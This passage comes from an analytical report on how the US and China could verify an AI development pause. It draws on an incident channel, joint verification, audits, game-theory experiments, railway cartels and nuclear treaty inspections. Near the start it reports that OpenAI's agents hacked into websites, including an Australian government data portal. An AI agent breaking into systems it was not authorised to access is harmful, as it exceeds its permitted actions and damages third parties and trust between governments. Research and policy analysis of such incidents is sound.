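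The channel would be most useful after an accident. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, warned that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could show that no deliberate attack was under way. Through the channel, the rival could promptly tell the victim what it knew, before the victim had to decide how to respond. Such an accident is an error of execution, and contrition works after these errors if both sides have the same account of what happened.

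Deliberate violations are different because a government that is secretly training a forbidden model will not report it. If its rival asks about an unexplained site, it can deny everything without penalty. A notice is stronger evidence when it commits the sender to something its rival can check, such as preserving records or admitting inspectors. Without such a commitment, each government receives only the other's claims through the channel and still has to judge them using its own intelligence.

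The governments may not even have the information to send. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. China has more regulatory power but divides AI oversight among several agencies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic reporting systems and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. He also thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

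IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a more developed body. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two countries would review incidents together afterwards. Each side could gradually learn from these reviews how often the other's alarms were false, which both would need to know before agreeing on a response. Few incidents would involve a suspected breach of a pause, though, so they would learn less about p than about q.

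### Producing evidence together

A joint body can avoid some of these problems if it produces evidence itself instead of exchanging what each government already has. Shih and colleagues, writing for the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, start by turning broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. "Neither country will develop dangerous AI" is too vague to verify, but a limit on the computation used in one training run is specific enough for both sides to check the same thing. The paper describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. Joint research matters because a government will discount readings from an instrument that its rival designed alone. The paper cautions that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research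 and testing.

Independent assessors could give governments a common reading of the evidence. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, but says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels that would standardise what different audits can conclude. Two governments may read the same audit and still disagree about how likely it was to miss a violation, a problem that the theory usually assumes away and that such a scale would help with.

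The assessors will probably have different access in the two countries. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories while models are in training. Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development. If evaluators worked inside American laboratories and only Chinese officials inspected Chinese ones, Beijing could learn much more from the published findings than Washington could.

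Confidential computing may make equal access easier to accept. It runs a program in a protected part of a processor, so an assessor can test a model without copying it and the developer cannot see or alter the test. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, piloted this approach with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and Lawfare argues that it could work at scale today. Anthropic had agreed to take part, but in a pact between rivals, both governments would also have to trust the processor. The result would cover only the model that the developer submitted, so finding undisclosed models would still depend largely on national intelligence.

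## Laboratory experiments on cooperation under noise

The theory does not determine which of its many equilibria two rivals would reach. To see what people do, economists have had volunteers at universities play the same game for money against strangers.

### Imitating an endless game

After each round, a computer ends the match with a fixed probability that the players know in advance. If the match has a 90% chance of continuing, it lasts ten rounds on average, and the players never know whether a round will be the last. The chance of continuing serves as the discount factor. When a match ends, each player starts another with a new partner. To create noise, the computer sometimes reverses a player's move (an error of execution) or misreports it to the other player (an error of perception).

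In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied errors of execution with 384 volunteers at Harvard. Matches continued with probability 7/8 after each round, and in the main treatments the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but saw only the move their partner ended up making, not the one their partner had chosen. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. The smallest benefit gives C = 1, T = 3, R = 0 and S = −2, and the largest gives C = 6 and T = 8, with R and S unchanged.

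With the smallest benefit, the perfect-monitoring threshold for δ is 0.67, so players with a δ of 0.875 could cooperate without errors, but with errors the only equilibrium is to defect always. Even the threat of permanent punishment does not deter cheating. If any defection triggers the punishment, the chance of triggering it in each round is 23% when both players mean to cooperate and 89% when one cheats. Cheating then gains 1.5 points and lowers expected future payoffs by only about 1.3. When cooperation gives the partner 4 points, the expected loss doubles to 2.6 while the gain stays at 1.5, so the threat works.

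Cooperation rose where theory predicted. In the last four matches, players cooperated 32% of the time with the smallest benefit, even though no equilibrium supports any cooperation at that level. With the larger benefits, they cooperated 49%, 61% and 59% of the time, so cooperation was far from complete even with the most favourable payoffs.

In experiments without noise, a stricter test predicts cooperation better than the bare existence of a cooperative equilibrium. It asks whether tit-for-tat is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner equally likely to play tit-for-tat or to defect always. For the AI payoffs under perfect monitoring, this requires:

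δ ≥ 1 − (C − R)/(T − S) = 1 − 1.5/2.6 ≈ 0.42

That is higher than the threshold of 0.32 because the test counts the loss from trusting a rival that advances, which depends on S. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the test worked less well with noise. It predicted a large rise in cooperation when the benefit went from 4 to 5 points, but the largest rise came between 3 and 4.

### Slow to punish

Players who had been cooperating often overlooked a partner's first defection. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leniency, and they use "forgiveness" to mean returning to cooperation after starting to punish. Both were more common when errors could change a player's intended move.

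| Chance that the computer reverses a move | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation just after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

*All rows use the largest benefit and the last four matches.*

A little noise did not reduce cooperation, apparently because players allowed for it. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. At the higher error rate, this leniency no longer made up for the damage errors did to cooperation.

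Leniency was also profitable. When cooperation had the largest benefit and the error rate was higher, the most profitable strategy in use was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Always defecting would have earned about 29% less against the same mix of opponents, yet an estimated 23% of players did it. Some had hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more.

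A partner who defects every other round never provokes tit-for-two-tats, but hardly any players exploited this obvious weakness. Defecting once at the start and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned only 0.2% more than the best strategy that players used. Exploiting leniency might be much more profitable in a treaty, and a government with a staff of analysts would look for ways to do it.

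The FORRT replication database entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* records one successful replication of the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. It counted as successful because it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

### Inferring strategies from choices

A player who cooperates throughout a match with a cooperative partner might be following tit-for-tat, permanent punishment or no rule at all. Noise helps researchers tell these apart because it produces defections that the player must respond to.

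The usual method starts with a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each player followed one of them throughout the matches studied, carrying out each instruction with the same probability, say 90%. At 90%, a player's 32 choices are about 530,000 times as likely under a strategy that fits 30 of them as under one that fits 24. The method finds the mix of strategies that makes all the players' choices together most likely.

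Fudenberg and colleagues tested the statistical method on simulated players whose strategies they knew, and the estimates were close. For example, when 28% of the simulated players punished permanently after three bad rounds in a row, the method estimated 31%. It can miss strategies that fewer than about 5% of players use. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) also cites an experiment in which researchers used a different method to get players to reveal their strategies. The most popular strategies were those that the statistical method identified.

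The method cannot detect a strategy that is not on the list, though. The 20 candidates in the Harvard study did not include contrite tit-for-tat, although players knew when the computer had reversed their moves and so could have accepted punishment for the resulting defections. The method also misclassifies generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random, as a rule that waits for three defections. When Fudenberg and colleagues extended it to separate the two, most of the leniency seemed to come from waiting. The finding that noise makes people more lenient is therefore more reliable than the estimated share of any one strategy, particularly because the raw choices in the table also show it.

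### When the public signal gets worse

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested a setting closer to Green and Porter's cartel. Their 240 subjects at Ohio State University could not see one another's moves. Both players in a match saw the same number, which varied randomly around an average of 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. A low number could therefore signal defection without identifying who had defected. Matches continued with probability 0.9, and the payoffs were C = 25, T = 28, R = 16 and S = 15.

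The table scales payoffs so that permanent mutual defection is 0 and permanent mutual cooperation is 1. The middle column gives the most that players could earn in an equilibrium that treats them alike.

| Standard deviation of the shock | Highest equilibrium payoff | Average payoff earned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 0.27 |
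| Perfect signal, new partner every round | 0 | 0.42 |

Noise reduced players' earnings, but by less than the theory predicts. Players earned less than the best equilibrium payoff when signals were clear and more than it when signals were poor. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that accidental choices may explain both results. When the best plan is nearly always to cooperate, a player who defects by accident sets off punishment, which lowers earnings. When the best plan is to defect, a player who cooperates by accident loses 1 point but gives the partner 12, so the average payoff rises.

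In the bottom row, people who met a new partner every round, and so had no future together to protect, still earned 0.42. The 0.47 under the noisiest signal is statistically indistinguishable from that, so it probably reflects a general willingness to cooperate that does not depend on monitoring and that governments may not share. The 0.70 at medium noise is harder to dismiss because it exceeds both the equilibrium limit and what strangers achieved.

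The best equilibrium in this game is a trigger strategy in which players cooperate until a very low number appears and then punish forever. At the lowest positive noise level, its payoff of 0.95 implies a false alarm in about 0.6% of rounds. The players mostly used a simpler rule, cooperating if the latest number was above some cutoff and defecting otherwise, so they could return to cooperation as soon as a good number appeared.

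### Public and private signals compared

Aoyagi and colleagues compared perfect, public and private monitoring in the same game, with 206 subjects at New York University. Matches again continued with probability 0.9. In the two noisy treatments, the signal of each player's move was wrong 10% of the time in each round (p = 0.9, q = 0.1). Under public monitoring both players saw both signals, and under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other. Average payoffs were the same in all three treatments: C = 42.2, T = 50.2, R = 19.8 and S = 11.8.

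| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

*The first two rows cover the last four matches.*

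Private monitoring did much less harm than theory suggests. Players cooperated as often as under perfect monitoring, and their moves matched in 66% of cases, compared with 71% under public monitoring. The overall gap of 12 percentage points between public and private monitoring was not statistically significant, but with only four sessions of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

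In theory, a player who is sure of the partner's good intentions should ignore a bad private signal, which removes the threat of retaliation. The volunteers had no reason to be sure, since an estimated 27% of players under private monitoring always defected. If the rest cooperate at the start, one bad signal in the first round raises the chance that the partner is a permanent defector from 27% to 77%, which makes retaliation sensible. Sekiguchi's construction deliberately creates the kind of doubt that these defectors created in the laboratory.

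The doubt fades as good signals accumulate. After two good signals, a bad one would raise the chance of facing a permanent defector to only about 4%. An estimated 20% of players under private monitoring used a rule that fits this reasoning. They kept a running score between −2 and 2, adding one for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and cooperated while it was at least zero. A bad signal in the first round led them to defect, but after two good signals they defected only after three bad ones in a row. Hutter's record-based strategy for computer players follows a similar logic.

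In the published version of the study, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the losses from noise. People adapt their strategies to the quality of the evidence, so a calculation that holds the trigger strategy fixed will overstate the damage from false alarms.

Knowing what the other side intended can also help. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) let players see both the move their partner intended and the move the computer carried out. Aoyagi and colleagues report that cooperation in that experiment was similar to cooperation in their own perfect-monitoring treatment, where chance affected only the payoffs. The comparison is loose because the two studies differed in other ways, but it suggests that accidents need not damage an agreement when the victim can recognise them as accidents. This supports giving a rival access to the records behind an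 overrun.

Learning the truth later may also help players cooperate. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder (2002), who occasionally falsified the payoffs that players saw. Players colluded more when the experimenters later revealed the falsifications than when they never did. A joint review that clears a falsely accused country would give governments similar information.

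### Punishing by the strength of the evidence

The belief-free strategies described in the last section make a prediction about how strongly players should react to a signal. Let r be the difference between a player's chance of cooperating after a good signal and after a bad one. If only the latest signal counts, and defecting gains the same amount whatever the partner does, the equilibrium requires:

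r = (T − C) / [δ(p − q)(T − R)]

With the New York payoffs, r should be 0.29 under perfect monitoring, 0.37 when signals are 90% accurate, and 0.73 when they are 70% accurate. At 60% accuracy, r would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so this kind of equilibrium does not exist. The reaction must be stronger when signals are less accurate because cheating is less likely to trigger it.

People tend to do the opposite. Aoyagi and colleagues measured an average r of 0.35 under perfect monitoring, 0.25 under public monitoring and 0.30 under private monitoring. Many players looked further back than the latest signal, which may explain part of the mismatch.

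Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2020), in *Accuracy and retaliation in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring*, varied the accuracy of private signals to test how it affects retaliation. Many of their subjects seemed to play generous tit-for-tat. The equilibrium requires subjects with less accurate signals to retaliate more, but they did not. An earlier version of the study (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2016) reported that subjects retaliated more than the theory predicts when signals were accurate and less when they were inaccurate. They explained this by adding naïveté and reciprocity to the model.

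Players seem to treat a bad signal as evidence of guilt and punish according to how convincing it is. That is a reasonable way to judge a person, but it punishes cheating too lightly where detection is already poor. Governments with the same instinct would respond weakly to an inconclusive satellite image, and a rival could count on that. Specifying the response in the treaty would help, provided leaders carried it out.

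### From volunteers to governments

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Defecting once gained a player between five and eight cents, and the average decision in the Harvard study took 1.3 seconds. A government would deliberate for weeks while its agencies disagreed about the evidence and the response. Larger stakes might make a government more careful about false alarms, or less willing to risk being the only one to hold back.

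Governments also lack the practice that the volunteers had. The published cooperation rates mostly come from the end of a session, after players had played several matches. In Ohio, payoffs were almost the same at every noise level at first and differed clearly only by the third match. In New York, a bad signal lowered cooperation by about 25 percentage points in the first match and by more than 50 in the last. A first AI agreement would resemble the first match, when people had not yet learned how much weight to give the evidence.

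The experimenters also told the players how the noise worked. The New York players knew that one signal in ten was wrong, and after each match they saw a full record of moves and signals. The US government would have to guess how often its analysts were mistaken about Chinese data centres, and would seldom learn the true rate. Errors in the laboratory are also usually independent, but Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed an experiment to test whether players can use correlations between signals, including a treatment in which the correlation makes full cooperation possible in equilibrium.

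Most of these results concern fixed pairs. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009), whose data Aoyagi and colleagues reproduce, players changed partners every round within groups of 6 or 14. They saw their current partner's move perfectly but not what happened in other pairs, and cooperation broke down even though an equilibrium could have supported it. Cooperation might break down in the same way in a pact where many countries each monitor only a few others.

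The largest difference is that no laboratory player can end the rivalry. A defector collects T for one round, then faces the same partner, with payoffs and the ability to retaliate unchanged. Punishment is just as easy to reverse. Cason and Khan (1999), in an experiment that Aoyagi and Fréchette describe, found no significant difference in contributions to a shared fund when players learned of one another's choices late instead of promptly. The delay did no lasting harm because nobody could use it to gain a permanent advantage.

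A lenient player loses little under those conditions. But in an AI pause with a ten-week response window, a government that waited for a second alarming monthly reading would usually react too late.

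## The record of cartels and arms control treaties

The closest field test of Green and Porter's theory comes from American railways in the 1880s, where the players had fortunes at stake.

### Price wars on the railways

The Joint Executive Committee was a railway cartel, legal in the United States at the time, that set the rate for carrying grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast and gave each railway a share of the traffic. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly records from 1880 to 1886 to test whether prices had switched between collusion and competition. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the cartel to find out what started its price wars.

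The cartel's manager, Albert Fink, had people count the grain wagons leaving Chicago, as Ellison explained in a 2022 lecture. Every railway therefore knew how much the others carried, but not whether they were giving customers secret discounts, so the warning sign was unusual traffic. The firms in Green and Porter's model instead see the price but not each other's output.

Porter estimated demand and pricing together. Ice on the Great Lakes helped separate them, because it stopped competing ships whatever the railways charged. The pricing equation allowed for one level of rates under cooperation and a lower one in a price war. Porter first used trade press reports to identify the weeks with price wars, then inferred them statistically from the data. The average rate was much higher under cooperation with both classifications. With the inferred one, it was about 28 cents per hundred pounds,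 compared with 16 in a price war.

The inferred price wars explain prices much better than the reported ones do, partly because they were inferred from prices. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, found an independent check in an 1893 Senate report, which records when the cartel departed from the recommended rate. By that record, 77 of the 328 weeks were in price wars, which is close to Porter's 82 and well below the 125 reported by the trade press.

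Ellison let the chance of a price war depend on whether one was already under way. His estimates imply that a war began after about 2.7% of cooperative weeks and lasted 14 weeks on average. Green and Porter's invented example had used 2.5% and ten weeks.

The evidence on what started the wars is weaker, because there were only 8 to 11 of them. Ellison found that a war was somewhat more likely after one railway carried an unusually large share of the traffic, or after total demand was unexpectedly high, but both effects were only marginally significant. Mariuzzo and Walsh found no effect from unusual market shares. In their estimates, the wars followed unexpected rises in the New York grain price, which came from outside the cartel. A typical price shock raised the chance of instability by about 3 percentage points the next week, and a lasting one raised it by about 15. The two suggest that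 each railway saw a boom, did not get the profit it expected and could not tell what the others had done.

This supports the idea that noise starts price wars, but not the prediction that nobody cheats. Ellison estimated that a railway that secretly cut its price could gain 10% of the market while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points, so cheating was profitable. He also found periods of suspiciously high demand, which suggest that some railways cheated. Fink may have been too reluctant to start a price war. He may also have had better evidence than the surviving data contain, in which case the deterrent was stronger than the estimates imply.

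Noise may not explain all the breakdowns. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) argues that heavy debt made the railways less able to keep an agreement, and notes that an express-delivery cartel in the same period, whose members were all creditors, had no breakdowns. A firm that needs cash for its lenders may behave like a player with a low δ. But the two cartels may have differed in many ways besides debt.

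### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium held for nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). American officials worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, but it ended the moratorium openly, announcing on August 30, 1961 that it would resume testing. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that President Kennedy ordered underground tests within a week. The United States did not begin its atmospheric series until April 25, 1962, so the Soviet Union had a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing, even though it had announced its breakout and nobody had to detect it.

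A permanent ban also had to cover underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes using instruments. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, an international group of experts estimated in 1958 that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. Each could cause a false alarm, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit some of the sites.

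The American negotiator Arthur Dean (1963) explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had counted at most 60 such events a year on their territory, which would mean twelve inspections. The American count was higher and would mean up to twenty. Better instruments later reduced the American demand to between eight and ten. By February 1963 it was seven, while the Soviet Union offered two or three, according to TIME's *World test ban chronology*.

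Suppose there are 60 unidentified events in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit. Three inspections have a 5% chance of finding it, and seven have about a 12% chance. If five of the events are secret tests, the chance of finding at least one is 23% with three inspections and 47% with seven. Inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first.

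In the AI example with δ = 0.95, permanent punishment and no false alarms, a 2.5% yearly chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. By that standard, even three inspections might have deterred secret nuclear tests, but the payoffs of such a test were unknown and differed from those in the example.

Dean objected that a quota of two or three visits a year would in practice give the United States only one, because it could never risk having none left. The same problem arises in von Stengel's model of limited inspections.

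*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as spying. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told the president in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that officials had considered falling back to five or six inspections but had no evidence that Moscow would accept. Wiesner thought Khrushchev might be bargaining, might not want a ban, or might be unable to go above three for internal political reasons.

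Real technical doubts also served political purposes. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Daley notes that opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the risk of being caught.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer and refused all inspections. The three governments then signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, so it needed no inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

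### Violations that took years to establish

The cases below differ in what outsiders could see, how soon they understood it and who held the evidence.

| Case | What outsiders could see | Time to discovery | Who held the evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A very large building under construction | About 4 years | The United States, from satellites | Protests, then a Soviet promise to dismantle it |
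| Soviet biological programme | Laboratories with possible civilian uses, and an anthrax outbreak | About 14 years from the treaty's entry into force to a defector's account | British and American intelligence | Private protests, then visits |
| 9M729 missile | Flight tests whose purpose was in dispute | About 6 years from the first tests to a public accusation | Mainly American intelligence | American withdrawal from the treaty |
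| Kumchang-ri | Large tunnels | False alarm, settled after about 9 months | The United States, then a visiting team | Negotiated visits |
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared nuclear sites | About 10 years | UN and IAEA inspectors, after a war | Destruction of the programme and broader inspections |
| Iraq in 2003 | Gaps in the accounts of old weapons | False alarm, settled after the invasion | Governments and inspectors, who disagreed | Invasion |

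The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar further inland could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government could not hide the building, so it claimed the radar was meant to track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The dispute lasted until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. The radar never entered service, so the delay did little military harm.

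The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people while it was a member. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether that was possible. Strong evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments protested in private, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. The programme was hard to detect despite its size because a plant that grows microbes for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons.

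The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, after the two sides had destroyed their existing missiles. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a new missile, the 9M729, in 2008. They said Russia tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some tests from fixed launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so the American case depended on showing that both sets of tests involved the same missile. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied throughout that the missile could fly 500 kilometres. More inspections of the old kind might not have settled the dispute, since a missile's range is hard to judge from the outside.

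### A false alarm and a missed programme

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. Four years later, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or reprocessing plant in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. North Korea asked $300 million for access. The United States refused to pay but increased its food aid, and in May 1999 an American team found an unfinished, mostly empty tunnel complex that was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor.

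The visit prevented a false alarm from destroying the agreement. But North Korea would have had time to remove equipment in the nine months between the public accusation and the visit, although it could hardly have disguised halls built for a reactor. The visit also could not rule out nuclear work elsewhere in the country. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium at other sites, and in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors an enrichment plant.

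Monitoring missed a violation in Iraq, and a later alarm about the country proved false. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong. They did not search for undeclared work, some of which took place in other buildings at the research centre they were inspecting. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large effort to enrich uranium. The IAEA responded by developing the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it more information and access to more places.

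The earlier failure made later reassurance less convincing. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that the nuclear programme had resumed. The chemical and biological weapons inspectors had found no stockpiles but still had unanswered questions. The United States and its allies invaded that month. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

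Inspections that find nothing may change few minds. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a rival has hidden weapons, and believes that inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding any that exist. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be about 82% sure. More inspections can lower this figure only if inspectors look somewhere new. Political leaders may also want a war for other reasons, which better evidence does not remove.

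### Two working standards

American governments have not required verification to catch every treaty violation. In 1988 the negotiator Paul Nitze described effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this test, the United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar early enough, but the Biological Weapons Convention failed badly.

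The standard leaves officials to decide what is militarily significant. It also tolerates small violations, which can accumulate or reveal a rival's intentions. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026, so the standard now applies to fewer agreements.

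The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Its timeliness goals reflect how long the state would need to turn that material into weapon components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
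| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

When the IAEA plans random checks, it commonly treats a detection probability of 90% as high and 20% as low. It usually keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5%. A test with p = 0.9 and q = 0.05 has a ratio p/q of 18, far above the 1.47 that permanent punishment requires in the AI example. But these figures describe checks on material that inspectors can reach. Such checks would not have helped in Iraq before 1991, where the most important material and equipment were undeclared.

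Even the IAEA's shortest detection goal can be too slow. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but its goal is to detect the metal's removal within a month. That goal is a compromise between leaving time to respond and limiting the cost of constant inspection.

The quantities remain in use, but the IAEA now adapts its inspection plans to each country. It can set longer timeliness goals for some material in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. These goals are useful only while inspectors have access. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable for five months to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, most recently estimated at 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%. That is about ten significant quantities.

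An AI agreement would require the same choices. Daley asks how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. He adds that discovering a forbidden model after a developer has trained and copied it would provide information but no warning. The threshold would also need more frequent revision than the IAEA's eight kilograms of plutonium, because better methods can reduce the computing needed for a given AI capability.

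### Cases that leave no record

The historical record omits violations that were never discovered, so it makes detection look more reliable than it is. Suppose states commit ten conspicuous violations, of which outsiders find nine, and ten well-hidden ones, of which they find one. Historians then have ten cases to study, nine of them conspicuous. They will overestimate how often monitoring works and underestimate how long a careful cheat can stay hidden. The Soviet biological weapons programme might still be only a suspicion today if nobody had defected.

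Successful deterrence is also missing from the record, because a government that considered cheating and decided the risk was too high would have little reason to say so. The record therefore cannot give a reliable value for p or show how many violations inspections prevented.

Governments also choose which agreements to sign. Gan (2026) observes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that earlier agreements among rivals on arms, ozone and climate relied on terms the parties could check. In the 1963 test ban, for example, negotiators dropped the part that needed intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman offer a theory of why agreements that need such access are rare. The Biological Weapons Convention did not rely on checkable terms, but the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it lost little by signing. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned, good compliance with such agreements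 is weak evidence that states would comply with more demanding ones.

Large nuclear forces made delay in detecting cheating less dangerous, so security did not depend on verification alone. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, so 50 hidden warheads would have added about 3%. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage by cheating, partly because American forces could survive an attack and strike back.

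Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race that could produce a lasting monopoly may give rivals no comparable basis for restraint. There may also be much less time to detect a violation than the about four years that the Krasnoyarsk radar went unnoticed. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has just paused, but less than six months once the pause has lasted two years, because the follower's computing keeps growing.

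## Dual-use ambiguity and plausible deniability

A government with only weeks to respond to an alarm has to work out quickly what it means, but most alarms about AI computing have a possible innocent explanation. A single cluster, a large group of linked chips, can be used to answer customers' questions, test a model for safety, analyse satellite images for an army or carry out a forbidden training run, and the building looks the same from outside in each case. Daley writes that a monitor judging whether a run stayed under an agreed limit might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what the training involves.

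The rule itself adds to the ambiguity, because negotiators cannot yet ban exactly what they fear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that the dangers of AI development are too poorly understood to ban dangerous development directly. It instead proposes a ban on large training runs, with an exemption for hardware too weak to perform one. A company could break this rule by training a harmless model of protein structures, or comply with it while training a dangerous model that needs less computing.

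### What an alarm is worth

When permitted and forbidden work look alike, p and q move together, since a threshold that catches most forbidden runs also flags many honest companies. Suppose readings from permitted work follow a bell curve and a forbidden run raises the average by two standard deviations. An alarm threshold that catches 60% of forbidden runs then gives a false-alarm probability of 4%. If the operator disguises the run so that it raises the average by only half a standard deviation, the inspector can still catch 60%, but the false-alarm probability rises to 40%.

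What an alarm proves also depends on how likely cheating was beforehand. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating this year, and its sensor has p = 0.6 and q = 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is true is:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24%

In 1,000 such years, the sensor would raise 30 true alarms and 95 false ones. An alarm raises the estimated probability of cheating almost fivefold, but about three quarters of alarms are false.

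A second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors have different causes. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds that cheating has occurred by p/q, which is 6 here, so two alarms raise the probability to 65%. If the first sensor sounds an alarm and the second does not, the probability falls to 12%.

Many sensors are not independent, though. A satellite's thermal camera and a meter on the power grid both respond to heavy electricity use, so a busy weather centre could set off both. Suppose the meter raises an alarm 60% of the time after a false alarm from the camera, and 80% of the time after a true one. The second alarm is then only 1.33 times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is not, and it raises the chance of cheating from 24% to 30%. A government that mistook the two sensors for independent ones would put the chance at 65%.

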